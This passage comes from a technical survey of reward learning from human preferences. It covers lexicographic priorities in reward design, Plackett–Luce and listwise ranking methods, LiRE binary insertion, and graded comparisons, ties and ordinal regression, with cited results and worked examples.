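- C beats A, because its lead of 1.2 on the first signal exceeds the margin.

A Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle. If the data contain each pair once, every outcome has one win and one loss, and the best fit gives all three the same reward, even though every pair had a winner under the rule.

If some pairs are sampled more often than others, the fitted reward depends on those frequencies. Suppose the data contain A–B and B–C ten times each but C–A only once. The best fit now puts A about 4.4 above C and gives C a 1% chance of beating A, even though C always wins under the rule. A policy trained on this reward would pursue A over C only because C–A was sampled less often.

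Hüyük and colleagues construct a similar cycle for choices that include random error. By their formula, two of the three preferences have a probability of about 48%, against 42% for the opposite choice, with the remainder undecided. The cycle still exists, but it is weaker than they say, because they state that all three probabilities are above 50%. They also prove that a single logistic reward can never produce such a cycle.

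People's choices can form cycles too. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles in which the one with the higher payoff had worse odds. Some regularly chose the higher payoff when the odds were close, but the better odds when the gap was large. A cycle in preference data is therefore not necessarily a labelling mistake.

Fixed bins avoid the problem. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) ranks a group of responses by correctness, then by length in fixed-size bins, and then by a reward model's ranking. Two responses tie on length only if they fall in the same bin, so no cycle can arise. The method then adds a rank bonus to the correctness reward, with a cap meant to keep a good rank from outweighing a wrong answer.

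With bins of width 1 on the first signal, A and B above share a bin and C is in the next one up, so the order is C, A, B. The drawback is that the bin edges are arbitrary. B is as close to C as it is to A, but it ties only with A.

### Inferring the priorities from choices

Where HERON asks a person for the order of priorities, Hüyük and colleagues' method, lexicographically-ordered reward inference (LORI), infers it from pairwise choices. It learns several reward functions, r₁, r₂ and so on, with r₁ as the top priority. On each level i, the chance that x is clearly better than y is

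P(x better on i) = 1 / [1 + exp(−α_i (r_i(x) − r_i(y) − ε_i))]

Here ε_i is a margin and α_i controls how consistent the choices are. Swapping x and y gives the chance that y is clearly better, and whatever probability is left is the chance of a tie. The model then adds up the ways in which x can win:

P(x ≻ y) = sum over levels i of [ P(x better on i) × P(tie on every level above i) ]

With one level and no margin, this is the Bradley–Terry model. LORI fits the rewards and margins together by maximizing the probability of the observed choices. Earlier methods for learning lexicographic preferences needed a list of relevant attributes and learned only their order, whereas LORI also learns the attributes. The user chooses the number of levels. Hüyük and colleagues argue that a few are enough, since more levels would rarely decide a choice.

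LORI still learns from pairwise comparisons, so it doesn't save any labelling. Its advantage is that it doesn't assume a single reward. But standard reinforcement learning needs one, so the researchers trained their policies with an algorithm for ordered goals.

Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated expert's first priority was for the patient's average white blood cell count to reach 5. Tumour shrinkage decided the choice only when two treatments tied on that. After training on 1,000 comparisons, LORI correctly predicted 92.4% of new choices, against 89.1% for a single reward. In comparisons with the simulated clinicians' policy, the treatment from LORI's policy was preferred 71.5% of the time, against 65.7% for the single reward's policy and 75.1% for the best possible policy. Some advantage was expected because the expert's choices came from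 LORI's own formula. LORI's lead shrank when they generated the choices from a single reward instead.

The second test used real liver transplant decisions in the United States. The researchers counted each transplant as a preference for the recipient over everyone else who was waiting, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons. They described each match by the patient's need (expected survival without a transplant) and benefit (expected extra days of life with one).

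A single reward traded one day of need for about 1.6 days of benefit, at any scale. LORI put need first and learned a margin of about 65 days. When two patients' need differed by more than that, practically no difference in benefit could change who received the organ. This fits actual practice, in which organs are offered according to how sick patients are and clinicians may then decline an offer in the hope of a better match. Because the answer was roughly known in advance, the test is reassuring, but it is little evidence of how LORI would do on choices whose structure nobody knows.

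### Priorities in language-model training

Several projects in 2026 built priorities into the rewards for language models, most simply by using a gate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model that answers questions about images. They check each response against a rubric, a list of written criteria, each marked essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, but it drops to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two essential criteria. They added the gate because high scores on additional criteria could otherwise offset an essential failure.

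The gate doesn't create a full order of priorities. With one essential criterion weighted 3 and one additional criterion weighted 2, a response that half meets the essential criterion and fully meets the additional one gets 3.5, while a response that fully meets only the essential one gets 3. The gate also removes all differences among responses that fail it, so a near miss gets the same score as nonsense.

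Yu and colleagues' full method beat training on answer correctness alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. These gains are weak evidence for gating, because the method also changed how the criteria were written, checked and rescaled, and no experiment removed only the gate.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, found a problem that remains even with a gate. They trained models on maths, code, instruction following and writing, with a primary reward for each task, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward for brevity. The auxiliary reward couldn't exceed the primary one on failing responses, but it applied in full on passing ones.

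The main baseline was GDPO, which standardises each reward within a group. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and one has a length reward 0.01 lower than the rest. Standardising gives that response a score of −2.47. In a group with four correct answers and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets −1.87. A trivial difference in length can therefore give a correct answer a lower score than a wrong answer gets in another group.

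CONCUR changes the auxiliary scores as little as possible while enforcing two rules. A response with a higher primary reward can't have a lower auxiliary score, and responses that all have the maximum primary reward must have equal auxiliary scores. For example, if two responses have primary rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 but auxiliary scores of 1 and −1, CONCUR replaces both auxiliary scores with their average, 0.

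The researchers tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks. All three had higher average scores with CONCUR's default version than with GDPO, rising from 54.3 to 58.7, from 58.4 to 64.0, and from 53.9 to 59.1. Dropping the auxiliary rewards improved maths scores by more than seven points but lowered writing scores by more than four, so CONCUR was better on average than either keeping or dropping them. But on one of the models, dropping them was best for maths and code.

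The improvement in maths isn't really evidence for lexicographic priority. Wrong answers already had an auxiliary reward of zero, so enforcing the order didn't change how they were scored. The whole gain came from no longer ranking correct answers by length, but a lexicographic order would rank them that way. One of the seven rival methods kept the auxiliary ranking among correct answers, and it had the lowest maths score of the seven on all three models. In writing, however, enforcing the order alone raised scores by at least 4.5 points. The gains in writing were smaller when a judge that hadn't been used in training scored the responses.

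Leng and colleagues also acknowledge the usual objection to strict priority. In CONCUR, any difference in the primary reward outranks any difference in the auxiliary reward, and they say this is wrong if the designer would accept a small loss in the primary reward for a large gain in the auxiliary one.

Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO) is less strict. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, apply the priority to advantages, which measure how much better or worse a response did than expected. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Write P for the primary advantage, Q for the auxiliary one and α for the auxiliary weight. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, PAPO combines them as follows:

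- if P and Q don't conflict in sign: P + αQ
- if they conflict: P × [1 − tanh(α|Q| / |P|)]

Because tanh rises from 0 towards 1, a conflicting auxiliary advantage can shrink the primary one but never reverse it. For a wrong but short answer with P = −0.5, Q = 1.2 and α = 1, a plain sum gives +0.7, so training would encourage the answer. PAPO gives about −0.008, which has the right sign but hardly discourages the answer. PAPO also preserves only the distinction between above-average and below-average responses. The auxiliary reward can still reverse the order of two responses on the same side of the average.

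Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths, with correctness as the primary reward and staying under 8,000 tokens as the auxiliary one.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Within length limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| GRPO with a plain sum | 51.0 | 81.2 |
| GDPO | 50.9 | 77.6 |
| PAPO | 59.9 | 87.6 |

The plain sum made the model more concise but slightly less accurate, a trade-off that a priority is meant to prevent, while PAPO improved both conciseness and accuracy. The averages are noisy, since two of the six benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and PAPO's largest gain over GDPO, from 43.3% to 70.0%, is a difference of eight problems. PAPO also had the highest accuracy in a test of tool use, and it improved safety in a test that ranked safety above helpfulness.

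When every answer in a group is correct, the primary advantage is zero. PAPO then ranks the group by length alone, while CONCUR removes the influence of length. Both beat GDPO in maths by a wide margin. These opposite approaches may both work because the length rewards differ, as Yuan and colleagues used a simple cutoff and Leng and colleagues used a graded score. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly.

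### A formula that rewards missing a priority

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small model to write research proposals. A judge model checks each proposal against five primary criteria, such as feasibility and method, and four secondary ones, such as writing and length. The paper calls its reward lexicographic. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria met. Otherwise, the reward is the total number of criteria met, primary and secondary.

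This formula can reward a worse proposal more. The last column of the table shows a weighted sum that would respect the priorities.

| Criteria met | Printed formula | 5 × primary + secondary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary, 4 secondary | 7 | 19 |
| 4 primary, 4 secondary | 4 | 24 |
| 5 primary, 0 secondary | 5 | 25 |
| 5 primary, 4 secondary | 5 | 29 |

A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones loses three points if it also meets a fourth primary criterion. The paper's explanation matches the formula, and its appendix gives no other version of it. Unless the training code differs from the formula, the model had an incentive to meet only three primary criteria.

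It's unclear from the results whether it did. After one round of feedback, the trained model's proposals met an average of 3.2 of the five primary criteria, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model. First drafts met about 1.5. Most of them probably fell short of the threshold of four, in which case the reward was usually a plain count of all nine criteria. The paper attributes the model's weaker scores on innovation and length to the strict priority of the primary criteria, but the formula gives them no priority below the threshold.

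### When a fixed weight is enough

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of strict priorities and weighted sums. Jia and How adjust the paths that a finished policy proposes, using costs they specify by hand rather than a learned reward. Their method changes each path to reduce the lower-priority cost, but only in directions that don't raise the higher-priority one. It then filters the candidate paths one priority at a time.

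In the delivery task, a simulated robot had to reach front doors between 9 and 66 metres away. Its first priority was to avoid kerbs it couldn't climb, and its second was to stay off lawns. A fixed weight between the two has trouble preserving this order because a long route can cross far more lawn than a short one. If the weight makes a kerb as bad as 20 metres of lawn, for instance, the robot would cross 10 metres of lawn to avoid a kerb, but not 30.

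| Method | Successful trips (of 60) | Lawn per trip (m) | Distance per trip (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 44.3 | 9.2 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sum, three best settings | 49.7–51.0 | 6.3–6.8 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Strict priority | 56.0 | 2.6 | 36.9 |

On short robot-arm tasks, where the costs stay within a similar range, a tuned weighted sum did as well as strict priority. Jia and How then varied the settings of both methods on an obstacle course. Strict priority reached 100% success at every setting from 0.1 to 1,000, but the weighted sum reached it at only one of the weights they tried. The best weight also changed with the strength of the steering. A fixed weight is therefore enough when the costs' scales are stable and someone has time to tune it.

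The filter's tolerances bring back a form of the cycle problem. With the outcomes A, B and C from earlier and the same margins, the filter would drop A for being too far behind C on the first signal, then choose B over C. If C weren't available, it would choose A over B. So the choice between A and B depends on whether the policy proposes C.

Strict priority also made the robot drive about 9 metres further per trip than the weighted sums did, to avoid about 4 metres of lawn. Some operators would accept that. An operator who would accept one extra metre of driving to avoid a metre of lawn, but not two, needs a weight because a ranking can't express that limit.

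## Rankings of several candidates at once

HERON's ranking orders signals by importance, but annotators can also rank the outputs themselves. In a ranking query, an annotator sees K responses to one prompt, or K clips of a robot, and orders them from best to worst. With K = 2, this is an ordinary pairwise comparison. A ranking of three contains 3 pairs, a ranking of five contains 10, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Developers can also produce rankings by sorting responses that annotators rated one at a time.

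### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as repeated choice of the best remaining item: the annotator picks the best of all K, then the best of the rest, and so on. If r₁ is the reward of the item in first place, r₂ the reward of the item in second place and so on, then

P(ranking) = product over i = 1 to K of exp(r_i) / [exp(r_i) + exp(r_{i+1}) + … + exp(r_K)]

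Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The probability that A comes first is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. Once A is placed, the probability that B comes next is 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731, and C must be last. The correct order A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49. The order B, A, C has a probability of 0.22, and the complete reversal has a probability of 0.02. The cross-entropy loss, calculated as it is for pairs, is 0.72 for the correct order.

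Under this model, A ranks above B 73% of the time, as in Bradley–Terry, and adding or removing other items doesn't change that. This is a strong assumption. Suppose an annotator is indifferent between X and Y and puts each first half the time. If the developers add a near-copy of Y, the model predicts that X will come first only a third of the time. A real annotator would probably still put X first about half the time and rank Y and its copy next to each other. This case is plausible because language models often give near-identical answers to the same prompt.

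The model also assumes that people rank items from best to worst. With the same rewards and the same kind of randomness, an annotator who eliminates the worst item first would give the order B, A, C 18% of the time instead of 22%.

### Fitting the whole ranking or splitting it into pairs

Developers can fit the reward model to the Plackett–Luce probability of each ranking, or they can split the ranking into all its pairs and use the Bradley–Terry loss. OpenAI split the rankings into pairs for InstructGPT, a 2022 language model that preceded ChatGPT.

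In the example, splitting the ranking gives three pairs with probabilities of 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881. Their product is 0.47, close to the 0.49 for the whole ranking. But multiplying them treats the pairs as separate answers. Unlike a ranking, separate answers can form a cycle, and at these rewards they would do so 13% of the time.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that both methods converge on the true rewards as the number of rankings grows. They also proved that fitting the whole ranking is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that with enough data its estimates vary less for the same number of rankings. In their simulations with rankings of four and nine items, fitting the whole ranking produced smaller errors, and its advantage was larger with nine.

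The proofs assume that annotators' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as when developers train only the last layer of a language model. The efficiency result does not apply if annotators rank in some other way.

A good fit doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. They propose scoring actions pessimistically when the data contain little information about them. They note that the problem remains with longer rankings, since pairs are a special case.

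### Near-certain preferences

Both models become fragile when annotators almost always agree. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example with three options. Annotators prefer A to C 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time, but nobody has compared A with B. Two reward models both learn the 98% exactly, but one learns 99.99% for A over C and the other 98.01%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first then predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper gives 96% for the first, which seems to be a slip.)

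Near certainty, a small change in probability means a large change in reward. A's lead over C is 9.2 in the first model and 3.9 in the second, while B's lead over C is 3.9 in both. A difference of two percentage points in the probability that A beats C, which could come from randomness in training, therefore determines whether the model scores A above B or gives them the same reward.

Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that the Plackett–Luce model is less sensitive in this way when a ranking has more than two items. They measure this sensitivity by how much of the range of possible probabilities makes a prediction change faster than the probabilities it depends on. The result concerns the predicted probability of a whole ranking, so it doesn't solve the problem in the example. Plackett–Luce makes the same predictions for pairs as Bradley–Terry, so two reward models with these scores would disagree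 about A and B even if both had learned from rankings.

### How long a ranking should be

Longer rankings contain more information, so they should reduce the number of queries needed, but for some time the theory didn't show this. Zhu and colleagues' upper bound on the error of the whole-ranking fit grows with the square of K, the number of candidates ranked, which they attribute to a loose analysis. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that the guarantees in several earlier papers don't improve with longer feedback and can get worse. They prove that longer rankings do improve sample efficiency under the Plackett–Luce model if the algorithm chooses informative sets of items to rank. They also found that splitting the same rankings into pairs can be faster to compute and work better in practice, so the whole-ranking fit's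 theoretical advantage may not carry over to real systems.

Annotators can also be shown the same items and asked to pick only the best one, which takes less effort than ranking them all. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) compared the two methods in a driving simulator and a lunar-landing game, using a simulated user who answered 25 queries with three or five options each. With either number of options, rankings produced learned weights closer to the true ones than best-only choices did. Rankings of three options did as well as best-only choices among five.

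One would expect roughly that from counting the possible answers, since three options can be ranked in six ways and a choice among five has five outcomes. Asking fewer queries was useful to Palan and colleagues because their system took about 45 seconds to generate each one. But their study with 15 human participants used ordinary pairs, so it doesn't show whether people can rank three trajectories as reliably as the simulated user did.

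An annotator could also name the best two or three items and leave the rest unordered. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) analyses full rankings and winner-only answers under a broader family of choice models, and lists such intermediate answers as an open question.

Rankings can only be so long in practice, because people have to hold all the items in mind. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to a small number of candidates for this reason, and cite a recommendation to ask for preferences over no more than seven options. Seven may be too many for long responses, since two-page legal answers are much harder to keep in mind than photographs.

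### Rankings from a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, doesn't get tired and can rank several images in one query. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to rank images from simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. After a warm-up, they sent the model four queries in each of 182 training rounds. Each query contained three, four or five randomly chosen images, which the model ranked by progress on the task.

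The researchers trained one reward model on the whole rankings and another on the pairs within them. They compared these with two methods in which the vision-language model received only two images per query. In one, they asked it directly which image was better. In the other, called RL-VLM-F, they first asked it to describe the images. The table gives the average success rate over five training runs.

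| Reward learned from | Drawer (%) | Door (%) | Button (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, whole | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Rankings of 4, whole | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings of 5, whole | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Two images, direct question | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Two images, RL-VLM-F | 92 | 39 | 28 |
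| Simulator's own reward, no learning from labels | 86 | 100 | 88 |

The best result for whole rankings was 86%, on the drawer task, but both two-image methods did better there. Splitting the rankings did better than fitting them whole in six of the nine matched comparisons. None of the nine differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, not even the largest, which was 26% against 7% on the button task with five images. With five runs per method and success rates that often ranged from 0% to 100% between runs, the tests could have detected only a very large effect.

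Katkuri and colleagues conclude that whole rankings are competitive because, on each task, at least one ranking size did about as well as the alternatives. This gives whole rankings three chances to do well on each task, one for each size. The best size for the door task differed from the best size for the other two tasks, so a developer would have to know the right size in advance or test several.

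More surprisingly, the extra pairs helped little. A ranking of five images contains ten pairs, so the ranking method had about 7,280 pairs over a whole run, compared with 728 for the direct two-image method. The ranking method did no better on the drawer, somewhat better on the door and much worse on the button. One possible reason is that the prompt required a complete order, even though random images from a robot's practice often look alike and a forced order among near-identical images is mostly noise.

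The choice of images seems to have mattered more than how many the model ranked. With only one ranking of three images per round, success on the drawer averaged 27% over three runs when the images were random and 93% when the researchers chose them from different stages of the task. The test was small, but the result agrees with the condition in Lee and colleagues' theorem that the items must be informative.

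Using a vision-language model also limits the choice of tasks. Katkuri and colleagues needed several attempts to find suitable tasks and camera angles, and the models they tried struggled with grasping. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policies in preliminary tests on a reaching task.

### Building a long list from ordinary comparisons

Annotators don't have to see many items at once to produce a long ranking. Listwise Reward Estimation (LiRE), which Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, builds a ranked list from ordinary comparisons between two trajectories. It works by binary insertion, much as a person might file a new card in a sorted box:

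1. Start the list with one trajectory.
2. Draw a new trajectory and ask the annotator to compare it with the one in the middle of the list.
3. If the annotator calls it better or worse, repeat the comparison in the middle of the upper or lower half. If the annotator calls them equal, put them in the same group.
4. Once the new trajectory has a place, draw another.

Without ties, ordering 100 trajectories takes about 530 comparisons on average and 573 at most. The ranked list implies a preference for each of its 4,950 pairs, about nine times as many as the annotator compared. LiRE trains the reward model on all of them.

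The program derived all 4,950 pairs from 530 answers, so they provide less evidence than 4,950 separate answers would. If A beats B and B beats C, the program adds that A beats C without asking anyone, so an error in either answer can make the added pair wrong too. The added pairs don't constrain the order any further, since a reward model that scores A above B and B above C already scores A above C. They do change how hard training pushes the scores apart, and it pushes hardest on trajectories that are far apart in the list.

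The list covers only 100 different trajectories, whereas 530 separate comparisons could have covered up to 1,060. To limit this loss of variety, Choi and colleagues start a new list after every 100 comparisons. In their experiments, 500 comparisons covered about 237 trajectories, rather than the 1,000 possible with separate comparisons, and produced about 11 pairs per comparison. Ties reduced the number of comparisons needed, because a trajectory that ties with another needs no further comparisons. Each list ended up with about nine groups.

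SeqRank, a 2023 method, compares each new clip with one it already has, so each answer introduces about one new clip, twice as many as in LiRE. It also links answers that agree. If B beats A and C beats B, it adds the pair in which C beats A. But the resulting lists contain only 2.3 groups on average.

### What the lists contributed

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE on eight simulated robot-arm tasks. They computed the labels from the known reward and trained the policies only on recorded behaviour. On several popular benchmarks for this kind of training, a policy can succeed even with a completely wrong reward, so the researchers made new datasets on which the reward matters. On one button task, for example, policies trained with the true reward succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 12% for those trained with a reward of zero everywhere.

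LiRE also replaces the usual formula for preferences. Where Bradley–Terry uses exponentials, LiRE keeps rewards positive and uses

P(A ≻ B) = r(A) / [r(A) + r(B)]

A trajectory with a reward of 3 then has a 75% chance of being preferred to one with a reward of 1. The formula makes the same predictions as Bradley–Terry if each reward is the exponential of the Bradley–Terry reward, so it enlarges the differences among the best trajectories. The table averages the published success rates over the eight tasks, each with 500 comparisons.

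| Formula and training length | Separate pairs (%) | SeqRank (%) | LiRE's lists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 300 passes through the data | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| Exponential, 5,000 passes | 57 | Not tested | 75 |
| Linear, 300 passes | 54 | 62 | 75 |

Changing only the formula raised the success rate of separate pairs from 40% to 54%. With the usual formula and short training, LiRE's lists added 6 points and did slightly worse than SeqRank. With either longer training or the linear formula, they added about 20 points. Ranked lists therefore helped, but comparing LiRE with a standard reward model without accounting for the formula would overstate how much. For example, LiRE with 200 comparisons beat separate pairs with 1,000, but only LiRE used the linear formula in that test.

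Variety mattered less than one might expect. In tests of different list lengths on two tasks, a single list built from all 500 comparisons did best. Compared with separate pairs, it raised success from 37% to 78% on the button task and from 70% to 99% on a lever-pulling task. But on a sweeping task with 1,000 comparisons, LiRE reached 76% while SeqRank with the linear formula reached 94%.

LiRE trains with a pairwise loss even though it has a full ranking. Choi and colleagues also tried a listwise loss, which did worse on five of the eight tasks with 500 comparisons and on six with 1,000. This listwise loss modelled only the chance that each of ten clips would come first, with target scores that the researchers set from the clips' ranks. It wasn't the full Plackett–Luce likelihood, so the result doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' proof.

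### Errors, cycles and human labels

One early mistake can put many pairs in a list in the wrong order. Suppose an annotator is adding a new trajectory to a ranked list of 63, and the new one is better than all of them. If the annotator wrongly places it below the middle trajectory and answers every later question correctly, it ends up just below the middle. That one wrong answer creates 32 wrong pairs, whereas it would have created only one if the pairs were compared separately.

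LiRE nevertheless coped well with noise. When Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the simulated answers, its success rate fell less than that of separate pairs using the same linear formula. On the lever-pulling task, LiRE with 30% wrong answers did better than separate pairs with none. Starting a new list every 100 comparisons probably helps, since an error can't spread from one list to the next. Random flips are also harsher than typical human error in one respect, because most human mistakes would be between similar trajectories and would move a trajectory only a few places.

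Human mistakes can also be consistent, and random flips don't test that. LiRE assumes that preferences are transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If an annotator's preferences form a cycle, they break this assumption unnoticed. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the list already has A above B. C goes to the bottom if the annotator compares it with B first, and to the top if the annotator compares it with A first. Either way the search stops there, and the annotator never makes the comparison that would reveal the cycle. Separate comparisons can record the contradiction, although a single reward can't represent it.

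The one test with human labels is encouraging but small. One of the researchers gave 200 comparisons for each method on a button task. With the linear formula, the resulting policies succeeded 91% of the time with LiRE, 74% with SeqRank and 43% with separate pairs. LiRE also led by a wide margin with the exponential formula. Because the only annotator knew the project, the test is weak evidence of how paid annotators would do with harder judgements.

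Binary insertion is also slower to organise, because each question depends on the previous answer. A company with 50 annotators can send out thousands of separate pairs at once, but it can't split one list among them this way. It could give each annotator a separate list, but then it would have no comparisons between lists.

Choi and colleagues present the ranked list as a way to learn how strong a preference is without asking annotators about its strength. If trajectory C ranks above B and B ranks above A, then the gap between C and A must be larger than the gap between C and B. But the ranking doesn't show whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C. The reward model estimates these gaps partly from how many other trajectories fall within them, so it can infer a large gap simply because the dataset contains many similar trajectories in that range.

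## Comparisons that say how much better

A graded comparison is a pairwise comparison that also records how much better the preferred item is. The simplest grade is a tie. Many interfaces add grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and some give the annotator a slider.

Grading how much better one response is takes annotators little extra time, because they have to read both responses anyway. Developers often waste the grades, though, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't take them as input. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta collected four grades for its Llama 3 models, then merged the top two and discarded every pair with a lower grade.

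### Fixed numbers for each grade

The ordinary loss is −log σ(d), where d is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, and σ is the logistic function. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe three ways developers have changed this loss to account for how much better the preferred response is. Meta tried margins for Llama 2, HelpSteer2 scaled the loss, and Apple used soft labels. The last two columns of the table show how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart when d is already 1.

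| Method | Loss for one pair | Strongest and weakest grade | Push, strongest | Push, weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grade | −log σ(d) | Same for both | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Scaling | −m log σ(d) | m = 3 and 1 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | p = 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.08 |

With a margin or scaling, increasing the preferred response's lead in score over the other response always lowers the loss. With a soft label p, the loss is lowest when the lead is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.9 for p = 0.95 and 0.6 for p = 0.65. If a pair with the weakest grade (p = 0.65) has a lead of 1, training therefore moves its scores closer together.

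Afsharrad and colleagues object that someone has to pick all these numbers by hand. The method has no rule for deciding whether "significantly better" should mean a margin of 3 or 5, and the numbers need retuning whenever the scale changes.

### "Slightly better" as a share of the population

Liu and colleagues give soft labels a meaning. They treat a label Z between 0 and 1 as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer response A to response B. Their one condition is that the labels are right on average:

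average of Z for a given pair = share of the population that prefers A

Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and annotators can rate A as "worse" (0), "same" (0.5) or "better" (1). The condition holds if 60% of annotators answer "better" and 40% answer "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It also holds if annotators have only two options and 80% choose A.

Both scales would lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but the finer scale helps when data is limited, because single labels stray less from the true share. In the example, the variance of a label is 0.16 with two options, 0.06 with three, and can be as low as 0.01 with five evenly spaced options. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, under their condition, no graded scale has a higher Rademacher complexity than a binary one. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, and a lower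 value gives a better guarantee of performance on new data.

They tested the result on two small language models, using labels from a much larger reward model. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters (%) | Gemma, 2 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three options | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five options | 81.0 | 85.8 |
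| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the gain came from adding a third option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the labels made almost no difference. The simulated labels met the condition by construction, so the experiment supports the theorem but doesn't show whether people's labels meet that condition.

Annotators' labels may well not meet the condition that a label match the share of people who prefer the response. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, so the label should be close to 1, but a person would naturally call the corrected response "slightly better". Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Their experiment used 80%, however, and the summary published with *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* in 2025 uses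 60% as an example. Even if annotators follow such an instruction, the label then measures how many people agree and again leaves out the size of the improvement.

### Ties

Ties are too common to ignore. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports tie rates on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The median was 11.4% across pairs of models with many votes, and 21.1% when the two models were nearly even.

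A tie doesn't always mean two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that draws were about 1.4 times as likely on the easiest questions, which almost any model can answer. This is a problem when ranking models but less so when training a reward model, because two correct answers to an easy question should get similar scores.

Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties in a training set of 32,768 pairs, giving each tie a label of 0.5. With only ties, the reward models did no better than guessing, since a reward that is the same for every response fits such data perfectly. With 25% to 75% ties, accuracy on RewardBench rose or fell by at most two points compared with training without ties, and accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose by up to 1.7 points. The clearest benefit was less overconfidence. The loss between Gemma's predicted probabilities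 and those of the large reward model fell from 6.5 without ties to 0.6 with 25% ties.

*RENEW* (2026) found less benefit in a related task, training models to predict what happens next in simple puzzle games. Including ties at 0.5 instead of dropping them made a small difference that varied from game to game.

A tie can also be an outcome in its own right. In the Rao–Kupper model, which dates from 1967,

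P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + λ exp(r(B))]

and whatever probability remains after both possible wins is the chance of a tie. With λ = 2 and equal rewards, each of the three outcomes has a probability of one third. Liu and colleagues reject this model because λ needs tuning and a five-level scale would need more such constants.

### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid the tuning by learning the constants from data. Their method is ordinal regression, which statisticians have long used for answers such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". It places thresholds along the range of possible reward differences, and each grade corresponds to the interval between two thresholds. For a grade between a lower threshold a and an upper threshold b,

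P(grade) = σ(b − d) − σ(a − d)

where d is now the reward of the first response minus that of the second, and can be negative. With a single pair of thresholds at −ln λ and ln λ, this is exactly the Rao–Kupper model.

If the thresholds were ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and the first response led by 2, the model would give "significantly better" a probability of 27%, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 20% and a tie 11%. The grades that favour the second response would have a combined probability of about 8%. Training minimises −log P(grade) by adjusting the thresholds and rewards together. A "slightly better" label moves the lead towards 1, the middle of its interval, and stops changing the lead once it gets there.

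The method needs a penalty on large thresholds. If every pair already falls in the right interval, each doubling of all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that without a penalty there may be no best solution, and in their experiments the thresholds kept growing.

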